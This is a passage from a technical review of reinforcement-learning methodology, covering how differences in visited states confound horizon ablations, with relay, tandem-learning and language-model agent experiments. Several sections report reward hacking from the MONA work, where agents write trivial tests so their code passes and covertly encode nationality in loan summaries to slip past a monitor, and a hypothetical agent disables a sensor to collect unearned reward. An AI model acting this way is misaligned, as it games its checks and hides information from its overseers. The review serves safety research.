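The Ant robot has four legs and is hard to tip over, so a bad start has little effect on it. Humanoid is the hardest to balance. In the worst combination, agents trained with the TD3 algorithm failed when started from 96.2% of the Humanoid states produced by agents trained with SA-PPO, a version of PPO designed to withstand errors in what the agent observes.

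The researchers watched the robots and found that each agent usually balanced by holding its upper body in a particular posture. An agent that took over from another had to move from the other agent's posture into its own without falling. A two-dimensional t-SNE map of states from six Humanoid agents also showed almost no overlap between agents, even those trained with the same algorithm. The map is only suggestive, because t-SNE preserves which points are close neighbours better than larger distances.

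The agents within each pair of columns had the same task and training algorithm, and differed only in their random seeds. Different seeds alone produced failure rates of 38% and 82% with Humanoid. So if a myopic policy failed at a similar rate in a far-sighted policy's states, its horizon would not necessarily be the cause. Researchers could check by also testing a second far-sighted policy, trained with another seed, in the same states. They would need several policies of each kind because results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points around the 38% average for SAC.

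An agent's own value estimates partly predicted whether it would fail. In Humanoid, SAC agents gave their own states an average value of 590. They gave states from other SAC agents an average of 305 when they went on to succeed from those states and 103 when they failed. The estimates in the two groups overlapped considerably, so they could not reliably predict the outcome of a single run. They would be even less useful for a policy with a discount factor of 0, whose estimates would not reflect a fall ten steps later.

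### Restarting from borrowed or remembered states

Starting training episodes from more varied states made agents better at taking over. In one experiment, the researchers trained extra SAC agents, then started most of a new agent's training episodes from states in those agents' best runs. They did not add the extra agents' data to the new agent's replay buffer, because most algorithms perform poorly when trained on actions their own policy would not take.

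With Humanoid, the failure rate on states from unfamiliar SAC agents depended on the number of extra agents:

| Extra agents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 38.0% | 55.7% | 41.5% | 24.0% | 11.4% | 13.2% |

A single extra agent made the problem worse, possibly because the new agent overfitted to the extra agent's way of moving. Training a myopic agent from one far-sighted policy's states might therefore prepare it for those states but not for another policy's.

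Self-Trajectory Augmentation, the main proposal, needs no extra agents. It saves states from the agent's own earlier training and restarts some episodes from them. A state qualifies only if it led to a high total reward over the following 50 steps. The method draws a random sample of the saved states and picks the one with the lowest value estimate, which is probably the least familiar. The Humanoid failure rate on states from other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 5.8%, without hurting performance on the ordinary task or adding training steps. The rate was 19.7% when the saved states were chosen purely at random.

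The method reduced the Humanoid failure rate on states from SA-PPO agents from 83.8% to 25.2%, so the agents were still not competent everywhere. They also moved into their own postures after taking over, which shows that better coverage during training had not made them visit the same states as other agents.

The method would need changes before it could help a myopic agent in the control room. It can restart an agent only from states the agent has already reached, so it cannot start the agent in a room it has never entered. Even if the agent did enter the room, the 50-step rule would tend to discard those visits and keep corridor states, because routine work in the corridor gives steady rewards while the control room gives none on arrival.

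### Exploring more widely

More exploration during training can also prepare an agent for states that its final policy rarely visits. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) showed this in a grid of 25 squares. During training, the agent always started in one corner and received a reward of 2 for reaching another, but lost 0.04 for each earlier step. In the test, it started from a third corner.

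They compared two ways of exploring with Q-learning. One, called ε-greedy, usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one. The other, called UCB, takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and $c$ controls how much it explores. The second term is large for actions the agent has seldom tried. Over 100 runs, both methods quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, UCB reliably found the best route, while ε-greedy did much worse and varied more between runs.

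These agents stored a separate value for every state and action, so they had no network that could learn to ignore part of the state. Policy confounding like that in the Frozen T-Maze therefore cannot explain the failures. The ε-greedy agents failed because they had poor value estimates for squares they had seldom visited. A myopic agent at the panel could have learned to ignore part of the state, have poor value estimates, or both.

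Jiang and colleagues also built Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), a method for larger environments. EDE trains several value estimates in parallel and explores where they disagree, since disagreement suggests that more data would help. On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, EDE's median score in unfamiliar levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. On Crafter, a survival game, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the standard method Rainbow.

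These scores are weaker evidence than the grid experiment about how well an agent acts in states it rarely reaches. Better exploration also helps an agent learn its training levels, and that alone can raise its score on other levels. Crafter generates a new world for every episode and has no separate set of test worlds.

Exploration can help even in states that an agent could never have reached in training, as in the experiment with new background colours described earlier. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Explore-Go*. The agent had to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training tasks had its own background colour and started the agent at the end of a different arm. On the shortest routes, the agent could therefore tell which way to move from the colour alone.

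Explore-Go begins each training episode with an exploration phase of random length. The state where that phase ends becomes the agent's starting state, and the agent learns only from what happens afterwards. The agent then sees each colour from every arm, so colour no longer predicts the right move. This would explain why agents trained this way coped better with new colours.

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, the same group later found that more exploration can worsen performance in new environments. The researchers trained DQN agents on 200 versions of a four-room grid and tested them on 200 others, comparing Explore-Go with the part of EDE that keeps agents exploring throughout training. Agents that explored continuously covered more of the possible states and actions, but they estimated values less accurately and did worse in the new versions. Making ordinary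 DQN agents explore more had a similar effect. The researchers note that these results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, and they did not test EDE as a whole.

Like the noisy reward estimates discussed earlier, this loss of accuracy may matter less at a short horizon. Exploration often leads to states with poor value estimates, and Q-learning passes those errors back to earlier states unless $\gamma = 0$. The same extra exploration might therefore help a myopic agent more than a far-sighted one, though no experiment appears to have tested this.

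Giving both agents the same reward for visiting unfamiliar states creates another difference between them. The far-sighted agent can plan a long trip to a distant room, while an agent with $\gamma = 0$ responds only to what its next step will earn. Explore-Go can avoid this problem because it uses a separate policy to explore. Researchers could use one exploration policy to choose starting states for both agents. The agents would then differ in horizon only during the training that followed.

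### Failure and motive at the panel

In an invented example, researchers place each policy in front of the panel in 100 runs. The far-sighted policy operates the panel properly in 95 runs and presses the sensor button in 40 of them. The myopic policy stands still in 80 runs, operates the panel in the other 20, and presses the sensor button in 5 of those.

The gap is 35 percentage points, but the myopic policy stood still in 80 runs, and those runs don't show what it would do if it could operate the panel. If it could, its overall rate might be anywhere from 5% to 85%. In the 20 runs where it did operate the panel, its rate was 25%, compared with about 42% for the far-sighted policy. That comparison is fairer, but those 20 runs may have started in states that happened to resemble the corridor.

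A task at the panel with an immediate reward, as suggested earlier, would show whether the myopic policy can work it.

The far-sighted policy needs the same check in states that only the myopic policy normally visits. Suppose researchers place the far-sighted policy in a side corridor next to an item that gives an immediate reward, and it walks past. It may have done so only because it never learned how to pick up such items, even though its behavior looks like a delayed-payoff strategy.

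In some environments, the far-sighted policy may be less reliable than the myopic one. In the Frozen T-Maze, an agent with a discount factor of 0 has no reason to prefer one move to another until it is next to a goal. It might wander through the whole maze, and its location would then correlate only weakly with the signal. If its memory went back far enough to include the signal, it would have to keep using it, and so might perform better on the ice than a far-sighted agent that always takes the shortest route.

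Policy confounding can also hide a strategy a far-sighted policy has learned. Suppose that in training the policy always switches off the sensor and then goes to a storeroom to collect unearned reward. The sensor is off every time the policy enters the storeroom, so its network can learn to ignore the sensor there. If researchers place the policy in the storeroom with the sensor on, it may try to collect the reward anyway and get caught. They might conclude that it has learned nothing about the sensor, even though it switches the sensor off first whenever it starts from the corridor.

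## Experiments that give two learners the same training data

If a myopic agent acts badly at the panel because it never practised there, researchers could train it on the far-sighted agent's experience, so that both agents learn from the same visits to the control room. But experiments with pairs of learners suggest that this often fails. An agent that learns only from another agent's actions can end up far less competent than that agent.

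### Active and passive twins

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) reported such a gap between two agents that learned at the same time from one dataset, which only one of them gathered. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) developed this comparison into *tandem reinforcement learning*. An active agent acts in the environment and learns from the results. A passive agent with the same network design and learning rule trains on the same batches of data in the same order, but acts only when researchers test it. The two networks start from different random weights.

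The main experiments used Double DQN, a version of DQN less prone to overestimating Q-values. Training lasted 200 iterations of 1 million steps each, and both agents learned from a replay buffer holding the active agent's latest 1 million steps. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent usually did far worse. The same thing happened in several smaller environments and with R2D2, a larger agent with a memory.

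After 100 million steps, the twins preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the replay buffer, averaged over the games. Their Q-values were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, but less similar for the others. Some disagreements don't affect the score. In Pong, for example, none of the three actions has a lasting effect in many states, and two agents choosing among them at random would disagree 67% of the time.

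The figure is still a reason for caution in shared-state evaluation, because these twins had the same horizon and the same data. As with the relay agents, researchers could use a second far-sighted policy as a baseline.

### A copy that gets worse

The different starting weights do not explain the failure. In the *forked tandem* experiments, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally for a while and then copied it. They stopped training the original but kept using it to generate data, on which they trained the copy. The copy therefore started with the same weights and policy as the agent generating its data. Even so, its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. The decline was slower when the copy trained instead on a fixed replay buffer, which held data from many recent versions of the agent.

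This decay could mislead researchers who try to remove a strategy by retraining. Suppose they copy a far-sighted policy that switches off the sensor, and train the copy on the original's data with a discount factor of 0. If the copy stops pressing the button, they may conclude that the delayed payoff had sustained the behaviour, when the copy may have become worse at everything. Training a second copy on the same data with the original discount factor would show how much of the change is due to decay.

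In the *MONA* test that started from a hacking policy, the myopic agent kept acting in the environment and learning from its own data, so this kind of decay is less of a concern.

### Does bootstrapping cause the failure?

Ostrovski and colleagues examined three possible causes, which can act together: bootstrapping, the distribution of the data, and the network's way of generalising. *Bootstrapping* means using a learner's own estimates as part of its training target. Q-learning, for example, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

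$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

so an overestimate in the next state $s'$ also raises the value of the state before it. An active agent tends to correct such errors, because it tries the overvalued action and gets less reward than it expected. A passive agent never makes that attempt.

To test this cause, the researchers gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, so that both networks trained towards the same sequence of numbers. The passive agent then no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent. But the performance gap shrank only a little, and the passive agent still learned well only in the easiest games.

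They also removed bootstrapping in a forked experiment. The copy learned by ordinary regression to predict the return that followed each action. Its predictions became accurate on the data, but its performance collapsed because it misjudged actions that the data rarely contained. A network with fresh weights learned to predict the returns too, but never played better than chance. The failure therefore occurs even without bootstrapping, although bootstrapping can amplify it.

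This matters for horizon ablations because a learner with a discount factor of 0 doesn't bootstrap, since its target is just $r$. If bootstrapping were the cause, researchers could safely train a myopic agent on a far-sighted agent's data. The regression experiments show that they can't assume this is safe, but the experiments didn't test a myopic agent directly. The regression targets included all the reward later in the game, while a myopic learner predicts only the next reward, which usually varies less and doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. A myopic learner may therefore do better, but it still has to predict rewards for actions it has rarely seen.

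### Rare actions and shared networks

Suppose the far-sighted agent has settled on one button at the panel and picks a button at random on only 1% of its steps there. If it spends 40% of its time at the panel, a replay buffer of 1 million steps contains about 400 presses of each of the other buttons. A lookup table could easily average those 400 rewards. But if a network trains on batches of 32 steps, any one of those buttons would appear in only about one batch in 78. In between, every update for the favourite button also changes weights that help determine the values of the others.

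The tests of the data fit this explanation. Passive agents did better, relative to their active twins, when the active agent took more random actions in training, and worse when it took fewer. Random repetition of actions by the game itself made no substantial difference, and it does not add new choices to the data. Larger replay buffers helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. (In the icy T-maze, a large buffer was enough to preserve performance, but those agents gathered their own data.)

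Training the passive agent more often on the same data made it worse, so too little training was not the problem. It performed as well as the active agent when it used all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only its own last layer. It also did much better, though not equally well in every game, when it learned to copy the active network's values for every action in each state, including actions the active agent had not taken.

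The paper's main text reports a smaller gap with wider networks and a larger one with deeper networks, but its appendix reports the opposite.

In a small environment, researchers can avoid the problem by using tables if the data include every action in every state often enough. A myopic learner's table holds the average immediate reward for each action in each state.

### How much of its own data a learner needs

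Letting the passive agent gather some of its own data worked best. In the games that Ostrovski and colleagues tested, the gap shrank substantially when the passive agent gathered 10 to 20% of its training data, and closed when it gathered half.

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, ran a similar experiment on 55 Atari games. One twin acted in 10% of the episodes and the other acted in the rest. Even with that 10%, the first twin did far worse. Coverage cannot explain the gap, because the twins shared one replay buffer and trained on the same batches. They differed in how closely the data matched what each of them would have done.

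Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in groups of ten agents that pooled their data. Individually, the agents in a group often did worse than a single agent that gathered the same amount of data alone. Larger buffers helped in two of four simulated robot tasks but left most of the gap in three of four Atari games. In the fourth game, Amidar, a larger buffer made the single agent much worse.

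These results suggest a design for horizon ablations in which a far-sighted and a myopic agent each gather half the data and both learn from all of it. However, if the myopic agent stays in the corridor, it gathers none of the data at the panel, even though it gathers half of the data overall. It then cannot correct its errors at the panel unless researchers start some of its episodes in the control room.

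### Newer learning methods

The tandem effect also occurs in agents that learn a model of their environment. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested DreamerV3, which learns to predict the results of its actions and trains its policy on those predictions. On 31 robot and game tasks, they compared an active agent with two learners that collected no data of their own. One learner received the active agent's batches in their original order, and the other sampled from the complete record of the active agent's training. Both generally did worse than the active agent.

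In a simple maze, three learners trained on data from the same source, but only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its route had a median of 650 visits in the training data. In the test, the other two strayed into places that the data barely covered, with medians of 37 visits for the learner given the data in the original order and 54.5 for the learner given the complete record. Matching training data in this way may therefore still leave large differences in where the policies go.

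Chen and colleagues also gave the learners the active agent's model of the environment, and in some tasks they still did much worse. Adding 10% of a learner's own data largely restored its performance. When learners gathered more data only after reaching unfamiliar states, they needed an average of 5.67%. Adding 1% made training unstable in some tasks and occasionally gave worse results than adding none. But in a simplified version of Space Invaders, the learner with the complete record solved the task without any data of its own, and faster than the active agent.

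Language models give a more extreme example. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved a model's answers during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They then trained the same starting model again on those answers, with the same rewards and in the same order. This second model's accuracy on a separate set of problems rose at first, then fell almost to zero by step 100. A standard correction for data from a different policy delayed the collapse until about step 600.

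Sheng and colleagues explain how a tiny numerical difference can grow. Let $\pi$ be the policy that wrote the answers to a problem, $\pi^+$ the distribution of its correct answers, and $\hat\pi$ the policy in the repeated run. Up to a positive factor, each update tries to increase

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \hat\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

where KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The first term draws the new policy towards the correct answers. The second pushes it away from the policy that wrote them. That push is zero while the two policies are identical, but once they differ it can drive them further apart.

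Replacing this update with plain imitation of the saved answers, both right and wrong, solved the problem. The imitating model followed the original's progress on four benchmarks with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. But imitation doesn't suit a horizon ablation. It uses no rewards, so it has no discount factor to change, and a learner that imitates a far-sighted agent's data learns the far-sighted policy.

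*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports a milder case. Two language-model runs with the same starting point and exactly the same data had training statistics that agreed to within about 0.1%. Losing one or two batches, or tokenizing the same text differently, made the learning curves diverge sharply, although the final policies performed similarly. Two learners with different discount factors make different updates from the start, so they would diverge even on identical data.

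### Different horizons on the same data

The nearest published experiments to a horizon ablation on equal data come from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which agents learn from a fixed dataset. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained learners with different discount factors on the same simulated robot data. In one comparison, the data for a walking robot consisted of 50 runs by a moderately skilled policy plus a varying number of fragments from random behaviour. The table gives the scores of TD3+BC, an algorithm that stays close to the actions in its data:

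| Random fragments added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.95 | 52.2 | 45.7 | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

The learner with the longer horizon walked better when the data was clean. When the data included 50 or more random fragments, it could hardly walk, while the learner with the shorter horizon remained fairly competent. If researchers then compared how the two behaved in an unusual state, they would mostly be measuring this difference in walking ability.

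Hu and colleagues derive a limit on how much return a cautious offline learner can lose, which shows why either horizon can do better. Measured in units of the largest possible reward, the limit is

$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{c^\dagger}{N}} + \frac{\gamma_e - \gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_e)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in training and $\gamma_e$ is the discount factor that defines success. $N$ is the amount of data, $c^\dagger$ is larger when the data cover the best policy poorly, and $C$ contains the remaining factors, which hardly depend on $\gamma$. With $\gamma_e = 0.99$, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 divides the first term by about 25 but raises the second from 0 to 80. The shorter horizon is therefore more likely to help when data are scarce or cover the wrong actions. The second term is usually far larger than the real loss, so the formula cannot be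 used to predict which learner will win.

How a learner adds up rewards can change its competence. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared offline learners with identical networks and objectives, except that one added up several observed rewards before bootstrapping. That learner did substantially better on many tasks. The method shortens the chain of estimates without giving later rewards less weight, so the discount factor need not change. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can prevent a learner from identifying the best policy.

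### Adding a far-sighted learner that does not act

Two learners trained on the same data can still differ in competence, and sharing data can create a difference that would not otherwise exist. For example, a myopic agent that would have become competent by learning from its own actions may do badly if it learns only from a far-sighted agent's data.

Applying this to horizon ablations is an inference, because both twins in the tandem experiments had the same horizon. No experiment appears to have paired a far-sighted agent with a passive learner whose discount factor is 0. The effect could be stronger in such a pair, because the myopic learner would prefer actions that the far-sighted agent seldom takes, or weaker, because immediate rewards are easier to predict than long-term returns.

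Researchers could measure the effect by training two passive learners on the far-sighted agent's data, one with the same discount factor as that agent and one with a discount factor of 0. Suppose the active agent presses the sensor button on 20% of its steps, the passive far-sighted learner on 6%, and the passive myopic learner on 4%. The active agent and the myopic learner differ by 16 percentage points, but the active agent and the passive far-sighted learner differ by 14 points even though they have the same horizon.

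The other 2 points are a fairer estimate of the horizon's effect, but they may be too low. If the passive far-sighted learner has become too unskilled to operate the panel, it can't carry out a delayed-payoff strategy even if its training favoured one. Researchers would need to check that it can still do the honest jobs before concluding from a small gap that the horizon hardly matters.

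## Language-model agents whose early steps create their later inputs

A language model picks each word based on the text in front of it. When the model works as an agent, that text usually contains the task, everything the agent has written so far and everything the environment has sent back. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, write this history as

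$$h_t = (x, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t),$$

where $x$ is the task, each $o$ is something the agent observed, and each $a$ is something it did or wrote.

A language-model agent's state is its transcript, and the agent writes part of it. If a far-sighted and a myopic agent word an early message differently, their inputs differ at every later step, even when both are on the same web page.

### How often two transcripts match

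If two agents would write the same next token (a word or piece of a word) 95% of the time, they would write an identical 100-token message in only about 0.6% of runs ($0.95^{100}$). If the state is the full transcript, the agents would therefore rarely be in the same state after one such message.

Visited states overlap much more if the state is only what the agent currently sees. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) relies on the fact that many environment states, such as a particular page of search results, recur across runs of the same task. But *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that steps sharing both the current state and the history are rare. *BLPO* (2026) notes that matching on the current observation mixes histories at different stages of the task, while a limited number of runs can't fill groups defined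 by detailed histories. As a compromise, it groups steps by a short record of what the agent has found and done.

A horizon ablation has the same trade-off that arose when the whole control room counted as one state. Two agents on the same search page may click on different products only because one has already read some product descriptions.

### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues ran two horizon ablations on language-model agents, both with Gemini 1.5 Flash and two steps per episode. In the coding task, the agent reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the model scores each test for valid input and a correct expected answer, but not for how well the tests cover the problem. The agent then sees the problem again with its tests and writes the code. Its reward is the share of those tests the code passes, minus 0.002 per character.

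An agent whose code is scored on tests it wrote earlier can earn more reward by writing easy tests. Ordinary training lets the code reward influence how the agent writes tests, while myopic training with MONA adjusts test-writing using only the score for the tests themselves. Over the MONA paper's ten training runs per method, the ordinary agents earned a high measured reward, but their code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The myopic agents earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

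The agents' outputs show how the gap developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the myopic agent also tested it on whole sentences.

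By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was testing a sorting function ten times on the same already sorted list, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. The myopic agent's code for this problem called Python's built-in sorting function. That code would also have passed the ten tests, but it is eight characters longer, which lowers the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent's code simply returned a constant.

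### Giving both agents the same tests

When the agents write tests, their inputs come from the dataset, so both get the same problems. The difference in their tests at this step therefore has no state-mix part and is entirely per-state.

Each agent sees the tests it wrote when it writes code. The ordinary agent's code may be worse because its tests are less demanding, or because it has learned a different way of coding. To separate these causes, researchers can give both agents the same tests and score the resulting code on a separate set of tests. The figures below are invented.

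| Share of faulty programs | Easy tests in the prompt | Varied tests in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent writes the code | 80% | 50% |
| Myopic agent writes the code | 30% | 10% |

If each agent uses its own tests, researchers see only the 80% and the 10%, a gap of 70 percentage points. With the myopic agent's coding as the reference, the difference in tests accounts for 20 of those points and the difference in coding for 50. With the ordinary agent's coding as the reference, tests account for 30 and coding for 40.

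Farquhar and colleagues do not report this control. They grade both agents' code with one separate set of tests, but each agent wrote that code with its own tests in the prompt. The control would be easy to run, because the tests are only text in a prompt.

Coding is the last step, so ordinary and myopic training both reward it only for the code itself. If the agents coded differently from the same tests, the difference would have to come from the tests each agent saw in training, or from changes in test-writing that spread to coding because one network does both jobs. A difference in coding would therefore not in itself be a delayed-payoff strategy, and the evidence for such a strategy is in the tests the agents write.

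That evidence is strong, but two features of the rewards complicate it. One correct test repeated ten times can earn full marks, so the myopic agent gained nothing by writing varied tests. It probably kept the original model's habit instead of learning to avoid the hack. The test score also has only a tenth of the weight of the code reward. Unless the training procedure rescales the rewards, the ordinary agent's test-writing was trained with a stronger learning signal as well as a longer horizon. Some details of the procedure are proprietary, so it is unclear whether the difference in weight matters.

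### Changing only the applicant's nationality

In the other task, the agent reads an invented loan application and writes a summary. It then uses only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. A monitor, also a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalises any reference to nationality in the summary.

The researchers built the data so that using nationality would increase the reward. They first marked an application for acceptance if income exceeded expenses, then reversed a random 30% of these answers. They then made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and every applicant marked "reject" English. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that compares income with expenses is right 70% of the time and gets an average reward of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, while one that uses nationality can get 1.

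Over five training runs per method, the ordinary agents earned more than 0.4 and the myopic agents about 0.4. Both received almost no penalty from the monitor. Nationality was the only information in the application that could raise the score above 0.4, so the ordinary agents' summaries must have been conveying it indirectly.

Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this with a counterfactual-input check, changing the nationality in each application while keeping everything else the same, including the correct answer. If an agent relied entirely on nationality, its reward would fall from 1 to −1. If it relied on income and expenses, its reward would stay at 0.4. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, while the myopic agents' hardly changed.

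This check avoids much of the state-visitation problem because it compares each policy with itself on two nearly identical inputs that the researchers chose. A difference in which states the two policies usually visit cannot produce the result.

The paper treats the summary and the decision as one process. The myopic agent may be insensitive to nationality only because its summaries don't convey it. If researchers gave the myopic agent the ordinary agent's summaries, its decisions might depend on nationality too. The paper doesn't report a test of this.

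### Replacing the decision-maker

An appendix to the paper tests the two steps separately by giving the trained agent's summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which makes the decision instead. The *learned decision advantage* is the share of the agent's reward that disappears with this replacement:

$$\frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}.$$

For the ordinary agent, this share was low early in training and then rose. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent first learned to write summaries that would sway an untrained decision-maker. This needed little coordination between the agent's two steps. Later, the agent's decision-making adapted to its summaries, so it could gain more from them than the frozen model could.

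The measure does not isolate coordination, though. The myopic agent's advantage was about 50%, and the ordinary agent's reached a similar value only towards the end. With a reward of 0.4, a 50% advantage means that the frozen model earns about 0.2, so it is right 60% of the time instead of 70%. The myopic agent gained this advantage without conveying nationality, presumably by learning to weigh income against expenses. Some of the increase in the ordinary agent's advantage could also come from better decisions in general. Repeating the nationality change with the frozen decision-maker throughout training would show how much of the effect depends on the agent's own second step.

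### Whether the myopic agents could have found the hacks

The exploration check mentioned earlier for the coding task is a single sentence stating that both agents explored multi-step hacks, without giving counts. As the ordinary agent learned the hack, it would have produced more examples of it, so the two agents' experience must have diverged during training.

The best evidence for the loan task comes from an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues ran for a different purpose. They trained an agent myopically, but based its approval score for each summary on the decision a frozen model made from that summary. The agent learned to convey nationality in its summaries, and changing the nationality changed the frozen model's decisions. A myopic agent can therefore discover such summaries when they earn an immediate reward. Difficulty in finding them is thus unlikely to be the only reason the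 standard myopic agent avoided them, although it may have tried them less often.

The starting model's habits also influence what an agent tries. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality was rewarded instead of penalised. The ordinary agent still did not mention it. The researchers think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality before training, which shaped its exploration. An agent can therefore fail to learn a behaviour that is immediately rewarded, so the absence of a behaviour does not prove that there was no incentive for it.

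In the coding task, the prompt told the agent that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because the original model was already good at such problems and the researchers wanted to leave room for improvement. They believe the prompt affected exploration in subtle ways. But without it, ordinary agents still learned the hack and myopic agents did not, so the gap doesn't depend on the prompt.

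A further experiment, which the researchers left out of the main paper, found no gap. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected agents under ordinary training to take turns winning at very low prices. These agents often tried ways of coordinating, and their rewards rose when they did, but they eventually returned to bidding up to their limits, as the myopic agents did. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up. An agent does not always learn a strategy that it has tried and been rewarded for.

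The loan results address the confound better than the coding results do, because they combine identical starting inputs, a causal check and evidence that a myopic learner could find the behaviour. The coding results have identical inputs only for the tests. Neither task has a counterpart to the gridworld experiment in which a myopic agent started from a policy that always hacked.

### Counting what an agent has seen

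In longer tasks, researchers can measure how much of the state space an agent covers, not only whether it explores. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two agents with PPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The only difference was that one agent lost 1/40 of the reward for success each time an observation repeated within an episode. After 100 training steps, the researchers ran both agents on the same 128 episodes in familiar scenes and another 128 in new scenes.

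| Scenes and agent | Steps that repeat an observation | Moves to a location already visited | Different locations per episode | Episodes in which the agent found the target object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes, no penalty | 59.3% | 68.6% | 4.68 | 76.6% |
| Familiar scenes, penalty | 37.0% | 41.3% | 6.17 | 87.5% |
| New scenes, no penalty | 61.8% | 68.7% | 4.87 | 64.8% |
| New scenes, penalty | 36.6% | 42.3% | 6.88 | 85.9% |

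The penalised agent also encountered more distinct observations during training, before its success rate exceeded the unpenalised agent's. A small change in reward can therefore alter which states an agent visits in both training and testing. In a horizon ablation, the same counts would show whether the myopic agent had encountered the relevant situations.

A longer episode can have more distinct observations even if the agent repeats itself more often, because an episode with $L$ observations and $D$ repeats contains $L - D$ distinct ones. The method compares observations as exact text, which suits ALFWorld because its messages follow fixed templates. Elsewhere, the same situation described in different words would count as new.

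Equal coverage would not guarantee equal competence either. Yang and colleagues measure coverage as the share of steps that lead to an observation new to that run. They took 246 pairs of failed ALFWorld runs and resumed each run from step 50 for 25 more steps. The run with higher coverage went on to succeed in 11 pairs (4.47%) and the run with lower coverage in 8 (3.25%), a difference too small to be statistically significant.

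### Continuing from another agent's transcript

Researchers can also give an agent a transcript that it did not write. *SWE-Residual* (2026) did this with coding agents, which had to continue from the state left by earlier work. Three agents failed between 61.9% and 81.3% of the time on tasks they had completed from a clean start, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Some of these failures would probably have occurred on a second clean attempt too, because an agent may have completed some of the tasks the first time by luck. But the rates are high enough to suggest that inheriting earlier work can itself cause failures, as it did for the simulated robots in the relay experiments.

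Earlier mistakes can do similar damage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted wrong answers into a model's chat history and found that the more it inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models showed this effect too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. An agent that makes early errors may therefore look less competent later than one that doesn't, even if training gave both the same ability.

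When an agent can change files or databases, the state includes them as well as the transcript. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that resuming an agent midway requires restoring the environment too, from a saved copy or by repeating the earlier actions. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how reliable such restoration is. They used 200 states from AgentCE-Bench, a set of planning tasks. For each state, five restored copies and one uninterrupted run followed the same scripted actions, and all six ended in the same final state.

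They then showed that changing either the transcript or the environment affects what an agent achieves. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, they stopped an agent after it had written to a database. They varied whether the transcript reported that the write had succeeded and whether the database contained the change. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continued from there, with these average success rates:

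| | Transcript reports failure | Transcript reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 45% | 28% |
| Change present in the database | 38% | 49% |

A report of success helped the agent only when the report was true. If researchers copy a transcript but not the environment that produced it, they may misinform the agent and make it look incompetent.

An inherited transcript can also make two agents look more similar than they are. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) switched between stronger and weaker models partway through shopping, travel and web-search tasks. The new model's performance moved towards that of the model it replaced. The size of this change correlated with the difference in ability between the two models ($r = 0.93$), even in comparisons limited to runs with the same earlier successes and failures ($r = 0.91$).

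Habits carried over too. After inheriting a smaller model's shopping history, a model that normally mentioned budgets and double-checked its work did so almost as rarely as the smaller model. The researchers measure such a shift as

$$\frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y},$$

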